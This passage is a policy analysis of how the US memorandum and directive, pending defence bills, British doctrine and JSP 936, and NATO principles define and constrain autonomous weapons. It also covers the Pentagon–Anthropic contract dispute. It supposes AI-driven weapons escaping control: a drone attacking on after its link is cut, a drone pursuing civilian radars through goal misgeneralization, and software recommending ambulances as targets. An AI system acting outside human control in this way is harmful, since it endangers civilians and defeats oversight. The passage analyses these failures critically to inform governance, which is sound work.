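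In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations. NOTUS reported in June 2026 that a Senate defence bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment. The bill would extend the directive's standard for weapon design to the software that plans how weapons are used, but it does not define the phrase either.

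The answer affects what the termination clause can stop. Suppose software directs a hundred drones, and one runs out of time and breaks off its attack. If each drone is a separate weapon system, the software can send a replacement with a new time limit. If the software and the drones are a single weapon system, there is a much better case that one time limit covers the whole attack and that sending another drone does not extend it.

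## The 2026 US memorandum on military AI and the contract terms of AI suppliers

The next version of Directive 3000.09 may have to deal with such software. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that do national security work.

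The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No revised text had been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one. The department could have revised the directive without publishing it, but it would then have had to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days and explain its reasons. The defence law for fiscal 2024 imposed that duty, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence bill (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

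The memorandum contains few instructions for the update. The new text must help ensure that the AI systems the department adopts respect the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's general policy. The memorandum never uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and its one reference to human oversight is a complaint that competitors neglect it. The department could therefore keep the current standard, tighten it or drop it. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 rewrite, thinks that an update makes sense given the pace of technological change, but that everything depends on its substance. His assessment is one of two essays in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

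### Four required properties

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that any AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable by design. The table paraphrases the definitions and applies them to the radar-hunting drone.

| Property | Definition | What it could mean for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Doing what is required, without failure, in given conditions | It finds radars in the terrain and weather of its tests |
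| Robustness | Keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | It still finds them in snow or under jamming |
| Steerability | People can shape the system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | Engineers can make it seek military radars and ignore other transmitters |
| Controllability | People can monitor the system and its results, and correct it when necessary | An officer can see what it is attacking and call it off |

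Steerability comes closest to goal-directedness because it concerns whether people can give a system its objectives, but the definition does not cover how broad those objectives are. A drone that accepts an order to clear a province is as steerable as one that accepts an order to strike twelve listed radars, so a weapon can fully meet this standard while having a nearly open-ended task.

The definition of controllability does not specify who does the monitoring, how quickly they must be able to act, or whether correcting a system includes stopping it. An air force that studied recordings after each flight and then retrained the software could claim to monitor and correct its drones, even if it could not have stopped any of the attacks. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, who wrote the other essay, takes the four properties to mean in practice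 that a system is "severable the moment it goes wrong". That would be a good standard, but both it and the termination clause in the 2023 directive are stricter than the definition.

The properties can conflict when a system operates outside the conditions it was tested in. Suppose testers flew the drone over farmland with a working link, but in war it flies over a snow-covered suburb where jamming has cut the link. A robust drone keeps finding and attacking radars, but nobody can monitor or correct it. The better it handles the new conditions, the more it does outside anyone's control. A drone that breaks off its attack avoids this problem but attacks fewer radars.

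The seriousness of the conflict depends on what counts as performance. If the written requirement counts only disabled radars, breaking off an attack is a failure. If the requirement also counts staying inside the area and ending attacks on time, a robust drone is one whose timer and boundary still work in the cold and under jamming, so robustness makes the drone easier to keep within limits. The memorandum does not define the "level of performance" that a robust system must maintain or rank the four properties, which leaves those choices to the people who write the requirements and tests.

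Steerability can also fail in a way that testers may not notice. If every strong transmitter on the test range was a military radar, the software may have learned to seek strong transmitters in general. This would look the same as seeking military radars until the drone flew near a civilian airport, where it would navigate, search and re-plan as well as ever but pursue the wrong target. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Robustness makes it more dangerous, because a drone that could not cope with the new surroundings might hit nothing.

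Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal attacks. Lost communications are one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy, but the group's paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that the fragility of current models is most dangerous when communications are lost and no human fail-safe exists. This is a good argument against relying on an operator to catch errors, but some fail-safes, such as a timer, don't need an operator.

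The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security by 3 October, some of which may be classified. These methods could determine whether a system gets credit for stopping. Basumallik and colleagues quote an earlier Pentagon AI strategy, which Hegseth issued in January, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That sentence is about adopting AI in general, but an official choosing between a longer test programme and an earlier delivery date would know that Hegseth preferred the earlier date.

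### Who may disable a system

The most disputed clause requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or block its use. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

The clause prohibits having an off switch as well as using one, so a company that has one is in violation even if it promises never to use it. A model that runs on the supplier's own servers is hard to reconcile with the clause, since the supplier can turn them off. The simplest way to comply would be to run the model on government-controlled computers and let officials decide when to install updates.

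The grammar leaves unclear whether the words about government approval apply only to modifications or also to disabling and degrading. Nguyen reads them as applying to all three. If they apply only to modifications, a supplier could not keep an emergency switch even if the Pentagon wanted it to have one.

Neither reading limits commanders and operators. The clause does not restrict the government's ability to stop a system, and the controllability requirement implies that someone in government should have that ability. In effect, only the military chain of command has the power to stop a system.

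Requiring official approval before a supplier can disable or change its product makes little difference for an ordinary missile, because the manufacturer usually cannot disable it after delivery. AI suppliers, however, may keep updating a model for years, and may learn of a flaw from other customers before the military notices it. Suppose a supplier discovers that its targeting software has begun to mistake ambulances for missile launchers. It can warn the Pentagon, but it cannot switch off or correct the software until officials agree. The longer they take, the longer the software may go on recommending ambulances as targets, unless someone in the military stops using it.

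Read literally, the word "adversary" would also make the clause count against drones that fly home when they lose their communications link, because an enemy with a jammer can prevent their use. The clause would instead favour drones that carry on. This reading is too broad, since an enemy can also prevent a drone's use by shooting it down, and the drafters were evidently thinking of sabotage and remote shutdown. But a programme office could still cite the clause in support of a drone that keeps attacking without communications.

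Agencies enforce the memorandum through their contracts. As far as the law permits, they must end any contract that involves, as contractor or subcontractor, a company that has repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year when national security requires it, and must report the exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring told its clients to expect the policies to become contract requirements.

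### The government's case and its critics

The government's main argument is that troops who plan an operation around an AI system need to know it will still work when the operation starts. The memorandum calls for a supply chain that "cannot be severed in times of conflict". It blames earlier administrations for relying on single vendors and for bureaucracy that slowed adoption, and it orders agencies to quickly bring in models from several companies. The White House also presents the policy as responsible, saying that commanders and agency heads remain accountable for how their people use AI.

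Much of this is persuasive, because a company's executives are outside the chain of command and an enemy could steal or imitate any signal they use to disable a system. Horowitz finds more continuity than change in the memorandum, arguing that experts from both parties have long wanted humans to remain responsible for military AI and that the memorandum's language on accountability is consistent with that position.

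Horowitz doubts the people who will apply the memorandum. An accountability framework works only if those who enforce it respect institutional checks, and Horowitz thinks the administration has shown throughout its time in office that it recognizes no limits on executive power.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, criticizes the 2026 memorandum for rescinding a Biden administration memorandum that came with a detailed framework. That framework prohibited some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny of others and listed minimum practices for managing risk. The new memorandum has no equivalent. It orders officials to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, but it does not require that policy to prohibit any use.

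Accountability also provides less control over a weapon in flight than its defenders suggest. If the radar drone attacks an airport, a rule that makes the commander responsible identifies who must answer for it afterwards, but ending the attack would still require a timer, a boundary or a working link built into the system.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The clause on suppliers followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The dispute became public in February 2026. According to Nguyen, the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government regards as a threat to its systems, and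 turned to other vendors.

The two positions would affect weapons quite differently. Anthropic's limit ruled out a whole category of weapon, including any that had passed senior review. The limit's scope would depend on how the category was defined. Under the directive's definition, Claude could not have chosen targets for a drone sent to find any vehicle of a given type, but it might have helped a drone pursue one truck that an operator had picked.

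When a contract allows "all lawful purposes", the supplier adds no limit of its own, and the law contains little about human control of weapons. The law of war applies to every attack, but the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment comes from a department directive. The department can rewrite that directive or waive parts of it, and a weapon could depart from it without breaking any statute.

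As a compromise, a supplier could ask to tie permitted uses to the department's policy on human control. If the contract refers to whatever policy is in force, the limits change whenever the department revises the directive, but if it names the 2023 text, they stay fixed until both parties agree to change them. The wording matters more now because a revision is overdue.

Anthropic challenged its treatment in court, and in August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). But the Pentagon had made a parallel designation under a different law, which a federal appeals court upheld by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models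 was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals court and the memorandum's clause on suppliers both treat a company's power over its model as the danger, whether or not the company has misused it. Almost any company that trains and updates its own models has that power. The government chose to apply this reasoning to one that had refused its terms, which helps to explain how another court could find retaliation. Neither ruling settled how much human control a weapon needs. Nguyen argues that Congress should decide this, rather than the laboratory, the executive or the courts.

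### The defence authorization bill

Both chambers of Congress included provisions on autonomous weapons in their versions of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy, but neither version had become law by early December.

The bill has been unusually hard to pass, for reasons that have little to do with AI. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin considering its version, short of the 60 votes required (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Democrats had blocked it over the war in Iran. The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense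 Authorization Act*, 2026). No final version was public by early December.

The Senate committee's text is much more detailed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text would legally require appropriate levels of human judgment and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Weapons would have to allow human supervision, intervention and termination, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic used to select targets. The text would ban using AI to make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would also forbid lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human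 judgment".

These rules would put more into law than the directive's general standard does, but they are weakest when communications fail. A fail-safe that hands control to a person cannot work on a drone that has lost its communications link. A weapon might also meet the requirement to "allow for" supervision even if it supports supervision only when the link works.

The committee wants the Pentagon both to regulate autonomy and to use more of it. It urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its text would set up a command for robotic and autonomous systems. Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt, but the administration's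 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Most of the committee's language comes from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The two texts differ, but the bill shows in detail how the senators tried to turn the directive into law.

It repeats the directive's termination clause almost unchanged, but applies the clause to an "artificial intelligence capability" as well as to a weapon. That seems to include software that assigns targets to a hundred drones, so reviewers would have to ask what ends the software's attack as well as each drone's attack. Review would also start earlier, before prototyping. One under secretary would replace the directive's three senior officials, and would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding.

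The bill is less successful at defining appropriate levels of human judgment. Level 1 covers weapons whose failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 covers those whose failure would pose a moderate to high risk. The bill does not specify what a person must do at either level.

The bill generally requires personnel to "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons, but it allows an exemption that matters particularly for weapons that operate out of contact. A weapon can operate without continuous monitoring if it has passed review, the Secretary of Defense finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. This is reasonable, since a machine might sometimes be more reliable than a tired operator. But the exemption also removes the weapon from the bill's operational testing rules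 and from the new review that other weapons need every three years. The ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply.

The House committee's draft takes a lighter approach, giving the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues quote a requirement to "preserve existing human command responsibility", with procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and terminates a use of force. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft did nothing to strengthen human control. The word "existing" supports that complaint, but identifying who must end an attack would be useful because the directive leaves this to each weapon's procedures.

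A separate bipartisan House bill is stricter in one respect because it would require commanders, for five years, to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Its main rule would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentional lethal use of an autonomous weapon. Any one of these is enough, so an officer who watched a drone choose its own targets could satisfy the rule.

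## British and NATO definitions that describe autonomy by its goals

British and NATO documents describe autonomy by how a machine pursues an objective. This is much closer to goal-directedness than US policy, which classifies a weapon mainly by who selects its targets. However, the first British definition was so demanding that hardly any weapon met it. The Ministry of Defence later wrote a looser one, but meeting it has little effect on who must approve a weapon.

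### A machine that understands intent

*Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (JDP 0-30.2, 2017), a Ministry of Defence doctrine publication for commanders and their staff, describes an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction". Such a system uses that understanding and what it perceives around it to bring about a desired state. It can choose between several courses of action without depending on human oversight, though people may still oversee it.

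An automated system responds to its sensors by following predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. According to the doctrine, an autonomous aircraft's overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be. As in Dennett's account of goals, someone who knows that a drone is targeting a radar can expect it to reach the radar without knowing which valley it will fly along.

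Understanding intent is a much harder test than choosing a route. Suppose a commander wants the radars in a valley destroyed by noon so that bombers can fly through, and at eleven the air force cancels the raid. A drone that understood the commander's intent and learned of the cancellation would see that the radars no longer mattered, while a drone told only to destroy radars would carry on. Understanding intent could therefore restrain a weapon as well as free it, and a weapon can pursue targets persistently without understanding why.

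Most existing weapons fall outside this definition. Phalanx, a ship's gun that entered service in the 1980s, has an automatic mode for destroying incoming rockets. The ministry calls it automated and says a person always sets the parameters of such a mode. Under the US directive, the mode would be autonomous but supervised, because the gun selects and engages targets itself. Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives on any radar whose signal matches one in its stored library, would also be automated under the British definition and autonomous under the US one.

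Weapons with learned software fit neither British definition well. Nobody can predict a trained neural network's output from a list of rules, but the network does not understand a commander's intent either. The doctrine says fully autonomous weapons do not exist and may never exist, which suggests the ministry would have called weapons with learned software automated too.

The doctrine's assurance about lost communications also seems to leave out the weapons most likely to search for a target alone. The doctrine states that all armed remotely piloted aircraft have an assured lost-link procedure, such as circling or climbing to regain the signal, returning to base, or flying to a safe area. But its definition of unmanned aircraft excludes anything meant mainly to deliver a warhead and not designed to return. Its examples are cruise and ballistic missiles, but the exclusion also seems to cover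 loitering munitions, which circle while they look for a target and destroy themselves in the attack.

### The ministry's reasons

The distinction was partly meant to reassure the public. In 2011 the ministry introduced the term "remotely piloted" to emphasize that people are involved in all the critical decisions of a mission. By 2017 it was complaining of inaccurate reporting about autonomous weapons, and of manufacturers who described products as autonomous when the British military considered them automated. It also tied the words "automated" and "autonomous" to its weapons policy and its interpretation of international law. If Phalanx had counted as autonomous, the ministry would have found it harder to state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them.

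Accountability is a better reason. Legal responsibility for an attack may lie with the government, the chain of command and the last person to authorize it. As the Ministry of Defence pointed out, this assumes that the weapon will keep behaving predictably after it receives its orders, and predictability probably falls as the mission and the surroundings become more complex. On a long mission in a complicated setting, whoever is legally responsible would have to supervise throughout. The ministry inferred that any armed system in service would need a two-way data link, though perhaps not a continuous one.

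This is a good argument for limiting where and how long a weapon works alone, but it does not explain why the definition should depend on understanding. Harpy follows a rule at every step, and the doctrine would class it as automated. Yet the longer it circles, the less its commander knows about what it will find, so the accountability problem applies fully to it.

The ministry also doubted that anyone would want a fully autonomous weapon, since such a weapon could limit the decisions open to commanders and politicians. The ministry wanted more automation instead, and gave the example of an aircraft that searches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. A person would then authorize any attack.

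The definition was so demanding that the pledge not to develop fully autonomous weapons ruled out nothing that anyone could build. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI warned that the government risked "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory" unless it clarified what counted as an autonomous weapon (Johnston, 2018, *UK Government is at risk of "stumbling into dangerous territory"*). The Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn the 2017 doctrine and replaced it with *UK Air Power*.

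### Control by setting parameters

The Ministry of Defence's policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) shifted the emphasis from what a machine understands to what people do. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can be involved by supervising the system live or by setting its operating parameters. According to the ministry, insisting on live supervision could needlessly hamper some weapons. For example, it says a ship's defences against hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than a person can react.

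That example is easy to accept because the ship's defences have only seconds to respond to an attack already under way. But the same wording covers the radar-hunting drone. If officers set its area, its flight time and the types of radar it may attack, they have exercised control through parameters, and the drone could then work without a data link. Five years earlier, the ministry had thought that such a long mission implied a data link. The 2022 policy also sets no limit on how broad the parameters can be. An officer who lets a drone operate over a whole province for a week has still set parameters, although a reviewer might find them inappropriate.

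An annex describes autonomy as "deciding and acting to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters", using acquired knowledge and a changing awareness of the situation. This description drops the requirement for understanding, so a drone that re-plans its search when a radar switches off has some autonomy. It also includes limits, which the 2017 doctrine and the US definition do not.

The 2022 annex repeats the pledge that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, but the pledge now rules out more than it did in 2017, when it referred to machines that understand intent. It now follows a description of weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement, which engineers could build today. How much more the pledge rules out depends on what involvement officials decide is appropriate.

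The policy also affects whether a project team considers objectives or limits first. The ministry compares AI to electricity. Planners of a major system start with the outcome they want, and do not usually debate first whether electricity will make the system unsafe. Safety comes from the processes that follow, and the ministry regards early self-imposed limits as likely to be arbitrary and soon out of date. This approach may be sensible for a logistics program, but it means that a weapons team may set an ambitious objective first and look for ways to bound it afterwards, when changes cost more.

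### The refusal to define autonomous weapons

On 1 December 2023 another House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. According to UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare* (2023), one of the report's main recommendations was that the government adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons. The committee thought that without one Britain would find it hard to make meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks.

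The committee proposed two definitions. A fully autonomous weapon could, once activated, identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. A partially autonomous weapon would have some decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identification or engagement. The wording for full autonomy closely follows the 2012 US directive, whose definition was widely used in international debate, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The committee was in effect asking Britain to classify weapons by function, as the United States does, instead of by whether they understand anything.

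The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) rejected the proposal, mainly for political reasons. Campaigners and some states tend to treat any official definition as a starting point for a treaty banning the weapons it covers. The ministry considered this a threat to British defence interests while Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and expected adversaries to support legal limits in public but ignore them. It added that international humanitarian law already prohibits the irresponsible uses that worried the committee.

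It also objected to the definitions themselves, because they describe what a system could do at one point in its life and ignore the controls that people apply at other points. A ban based on them might cover a weapon that its users always prevented from acting autonomously. This is a real problem, but the committee could have avoided it by including a test like the one in the US directive, where the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends partly on how users intend to operate the weapon.

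Earl Attlee, a Conservative peer, offered a different defence in April 2024. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) records him as saying that a definition might exclude developments nobody had anticipated. That is a danger for definitions that name a technology, but the one the committee had recommended did not, and the US wording of 2012 still applies to drones that its drafters could not have seen. Computer Weekly reported that other peers disagreed about the refusal. Some wanted far more caution, while others wanted fewer restraints so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries.

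Britain still promises not to develop fully autonomous weapons, but the Ministry of Defence has refused to give the phrase an official definition, so Parliament cannot easily check whether a given weapon breaks the promise. The ministry did not discuss this problem.

### What a project team has to do

Nine months later the Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, a directive for all defence projects that include AI. It gives a working description of autonomous systems in general, though not of weapons in particular, as "capable of acting on high-level goal-setting provided by human operators".

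Much of the rest repeats the 2017 definition, including the desired state and the choice between courses of action. But the system now only has to act on a goal, without understanding anyone's intent. The ministry wrote in 2017 that the overall activity of an autonomous aircraft "will be predictable", but in 2024 it wrote only that the overall activity of an autonomous system "may be". The new text adds that machine learning may let such systems change their own actions without human intervention. Automated systems are those that perform only pre-programmed actions.

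JSP 936 does not list acceptable and unacceptable weapons. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, and that most concepts could be made acceptable with enough work on the machine or the organization around it. Each project team must therefore show where people exercise control.

According to the 2024 reply to the Lords, the ministry takes "context" to include the system's purpose, its surroundings, the likely threats and the risks of its behaviour, so a battle at sea might justify more autonomous operation than a fight in a city. "Human involvement" covers every point at which qualified people use their judgement to influence, direct or limit the system. Some come long before launch, in testing and training, and others afterwards, in investigations and software updates.

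A team buying the radar-hunting drone would have to turn these requirements into documents and tests. If the drone has one mode that requires permission for each attack and another in which it attacks by itself, the team must assess how both modes affect people. It must set out where humans are involved and who is responsible in every agreed context of use. For the independent mode, that might mean naming the officer who chooses the area and the specialist who approves the list of radar types. If the service later wants to use the drone near cities instead of in open country, the team must re-examine all of this.

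The team must also define the conditions the drone is meant to work in and have measures to constrain its behaviour. JSP 936 mentions limits on place, time and function, which for the drone could be a boundary, a timer and a rule against attacking anything except listed radars. Tests must cover the edges of the intended conditions and show that the drone behaves safely when it meets something outside them, such as a civilian airport's radar in an area where planners expected only military ones.

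These rules are fairly demanding, and some are more specific than anything in the 2022 policy. But in JSP 936, "must" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, and some of the instructions that most affect a machine's objective use "should". Teams *should* state performance requirements clearly, and they *should* justify and document the measures of performance they use to optimize an AI design. For a drone trained by trial and error, such a measure might be the number of radars disabled in simulation, and it would largely determine what the drone pursues.

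Requirements are harder to trace through learned software than through hand-written software, where engineers break a requirement down into smaller ones and link each to a piece of code. Suppose the requirement is to disable 80% of the radars in an area. In a hand-written program, an inspector can find the rule that ranks targets and the one that sends the drone back for a radar it missed. With a trained network, the Ministry of Defence acknowledges, requirements often can't be traced all the way to the code. The team must then show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. That is the right standard, but the team will struggle to meet it if nobody has recorded why the training rewarded one result and not another.

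### Who accepts the risk

Each use of AI must have an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The rating determines who has to approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or by exception ministers |
| Major | A body that covers the whole department, such as its requirements or investment committee |
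| Moderate or minor | The service or other large organization running the project, which can delegate the decision |

The rating is based on the risk that remains if all the planned controls work as intended. A drone with a very broad objective could therefore receive a moderate rating because of its boundary and timer, and its own service could approve it. If the boundary depends on satellite navigation and an enemy jams the signal, the true risk is higher than the one the service accepted. The rating may miss this unless the people who set it test the controls under jamming. The directive gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical attacks. Teams must refer such projects to the ministry's AI policy unit when the ethical risk is high enough to need approval at the top of the department.

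In the United States, an autonomous weapon's capabilities determine whether three senior officials review it, though some weapons are exempt. Britain sends a weapon to its most senior officials if the project team judges it risky enough. The British method could catch a dangerous targeting program that doesn't count as an autonomous weapon, but it relies more on the team's honesty and imagination.

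Each armed service and other major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that its AI projects have proper checks and that the organization identifies and manages any trade-off between ethical risk and military effectiveness. The organization's board reports to the second permanent secretary every year.

If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. This rule applies to the system as a whole and does not specify what a drone should do in flight. Under JSP 936, teams should consider carefully whether a failing system should "fail safe" (stop safely) or "fail operational" (keep working). JSP 936 does not prescribe either option, and it has no equivalent of the US clause requiring a weapon to end an engagement it cannot complete as its operators intended.

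The ministry described JSP 936 as an ideal end state and allowed teams that could not yet comply to plan how to reach it. By 2025 every major organization in the ministry had appointed its senior officer, according to *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a ministry report covered in UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The law firm Burges Salmon says the ministry's Defence AI Centre has also published a handbook for people who develop AI under the directive.

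Outsiders still cannot see how teams calculate the ratings. JSP 936 leaves the method to a second part, which the educational website Military Ethics lists as unavailable to the public. Meanwhile, pressure to move quickly has grown. After the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, the government set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to get AI to front-line forces sooner, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*. The ministry had promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

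### NATO's definition and principles

NATO has found it easier to agree on terms for aircraft than on terms for autonomy. According to British doctrine from 2017, NATO had by then agreed definitions of an unmanned aircraft system and a remotely piloted aircraft. The definition of a remotely piloted aircraft depends on whether the pilot has the same training and certification as the pilot of a crewed aircraft, not on what the machine decides.

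JSP 936 quotes a broader definition from a 2020 NATO report on science and technology trends. Under this definition, a system is autonomous if it can deal with uncertainty and pursue its goals by "independently composing and selecting among different courses of action", using its knowledge and its understanding of its own state and surroundings. Autonomy comes in degrees, from fully manual to fully autonomous.

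The word "composing" makes this the closest of the official definitions to goal-directedness. A system that composes its own routes may find one that its designers never listed, even when every listed route fails. But the definition sets no bounds on the goal, so it covers both a drone that hunts radars across a continent and one confined to a single valley. It also comes from a science report, so no NATO member is obliged to use it.

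One intended outcome of NATO's policy on autonomous systems is a shared understanding of such systems. NATO's published summary of the policy applies six Principles of Responsible Use to autonomous systems that use AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability is the most relevant to what ends an attack, since the word implies that people can keep a system under control. But the summary does not define the term or mention stopping a weapon or losing contact with one.

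The principles are a "common baseline", and a Data and AI Review Board is putting them into practice. According to the British ministry, the board has been developing a certification standard for responsible AI. The summary doesn't require members to submit weapons for approval or set any consequence for ignoring a principle. On lethal autonomous weapons, NATO aligns itself with guiding principles that the parties to a United Nations weapons convention endorsed in 2019. These confirm that international humanitarian law applies to such weapons, as it would without the guiding principles.

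Britain's Ministry of Defence calls its AI principles closely aligned with NATO's, but under JSP 936, a British organization that wants to use foreign AI must still satisfy itself that the product meets British policy, with no exception for allies. If France or Norway had approved the radar-hunting drone under NATO's six principles, Britain would still carry out its own check.

*Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026) is a paper from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), an alliance military research centre in Germany whose papers do not represent NATO policy. It describes aircraft with "mission-level autonomy", which means that they carry out tactical tasks without continuous control by an operator and work with crewed aircraft much as a human wingman would. In the paper's scenario, they suppress Russian air defences around Kaliningrad at the start of a war, which is the radar-hunting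 drone's job on a larger scale.

JAPCC expects the aircraft to stay aligned with the commander's intent, a phrase that recalls the British doctrine of 2017. That doctrine treated the need to understand intent as a reason such machines might never exist, while JAPCC's 2026 paper treats it as part of what makes them useful. But the 2026 paper also calls for a human "custodial operator" in another aircraft or a command post to ensure they use their weapons appropriately. That operator needs a working link to the aircraft, and the link is likely to be lost near the defences around Kaliningrad.

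### One drone under each definition

Three versions of the drone that searches an area for radars illustrate the differences. The first flies a set pattern and dives on the first signal that matches its library. The second, which is more capable, searches, ranks the radars it finds and re-plans when one switches off. The third has the same software as the second, but an operator has to select each radar before the drone attacks it. The table shows how each text would probably classify them, assuming the attacks could kill people.

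| Text | Set pattern, first match | Searches and re-plans | Re-plans, operator selects each radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | Autonomous | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| British doctrine (2017) | Automated | Automated, since it does not understand intent | Automated |
| Lords committee's proposal (2023) | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous | Partially autonomous |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Automated | Autonomous | Autonomous in its search |
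| NATO science report (2020) | Low on the scale | High on the scale | High in its search, lower overall |

The US classification changes when an operator starts selecting the targets, but not when the drone gains the ability to re-plan. Under JSP 936, the ability to re-plan moves the drone from automated to autonomous, and the operator's role makes little difference because the description allows for human oversight alongside autonomy. The US definition is therefore more useful for determining whether a person chose what the weapon attacks, and the British and NATO definitions are more useful for determining how freely it pursues its objective.

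Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that official definitions focus on different aspects of these weapons and so lead to different ways of dealing with their ethical and legal problems. They think this harms both understanding and agreement. For example, if American and British officers on a joint operation were using identical drones of the simplest kind and had to report whether these were autonomous weapons, the Americans would answer yes and the British could answer no.

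The classifications also have different effects. An American drone may need senior review if it counts as autonomous, whereas a British drone's risk rating determines who must approve it, whether or not it counts as autonomous under JSP 936. If the simplest drone matches signals by fixed rules and contains no AI, the US directive still covers it in full, but JSP 936 does not apply, though the drone would still need the legal review that Britain gives every new weapon.

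Both countries have flexible requirements for human involvement. Scharre notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. The British phrase serves much the same purpose, and neither phrase requires a person to approve each strike.

The texts differ more when something goes wrong. Suppose the re-planning drone has lost its link and is heading for a radar that it cannot reach in the time allowed. The US termination clause requires it to break off. JSP 936 requires the project team to have set limits on the drone's behaviour, and a time limit would be an obvious choice, but the team decides what the drone does when it reaches that limit. NATO's principle of governability suggests that somebody should be able to stop the drone, but each member has to work out how to do so without a link.

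## Patriot in 2003: what human supervision achieved

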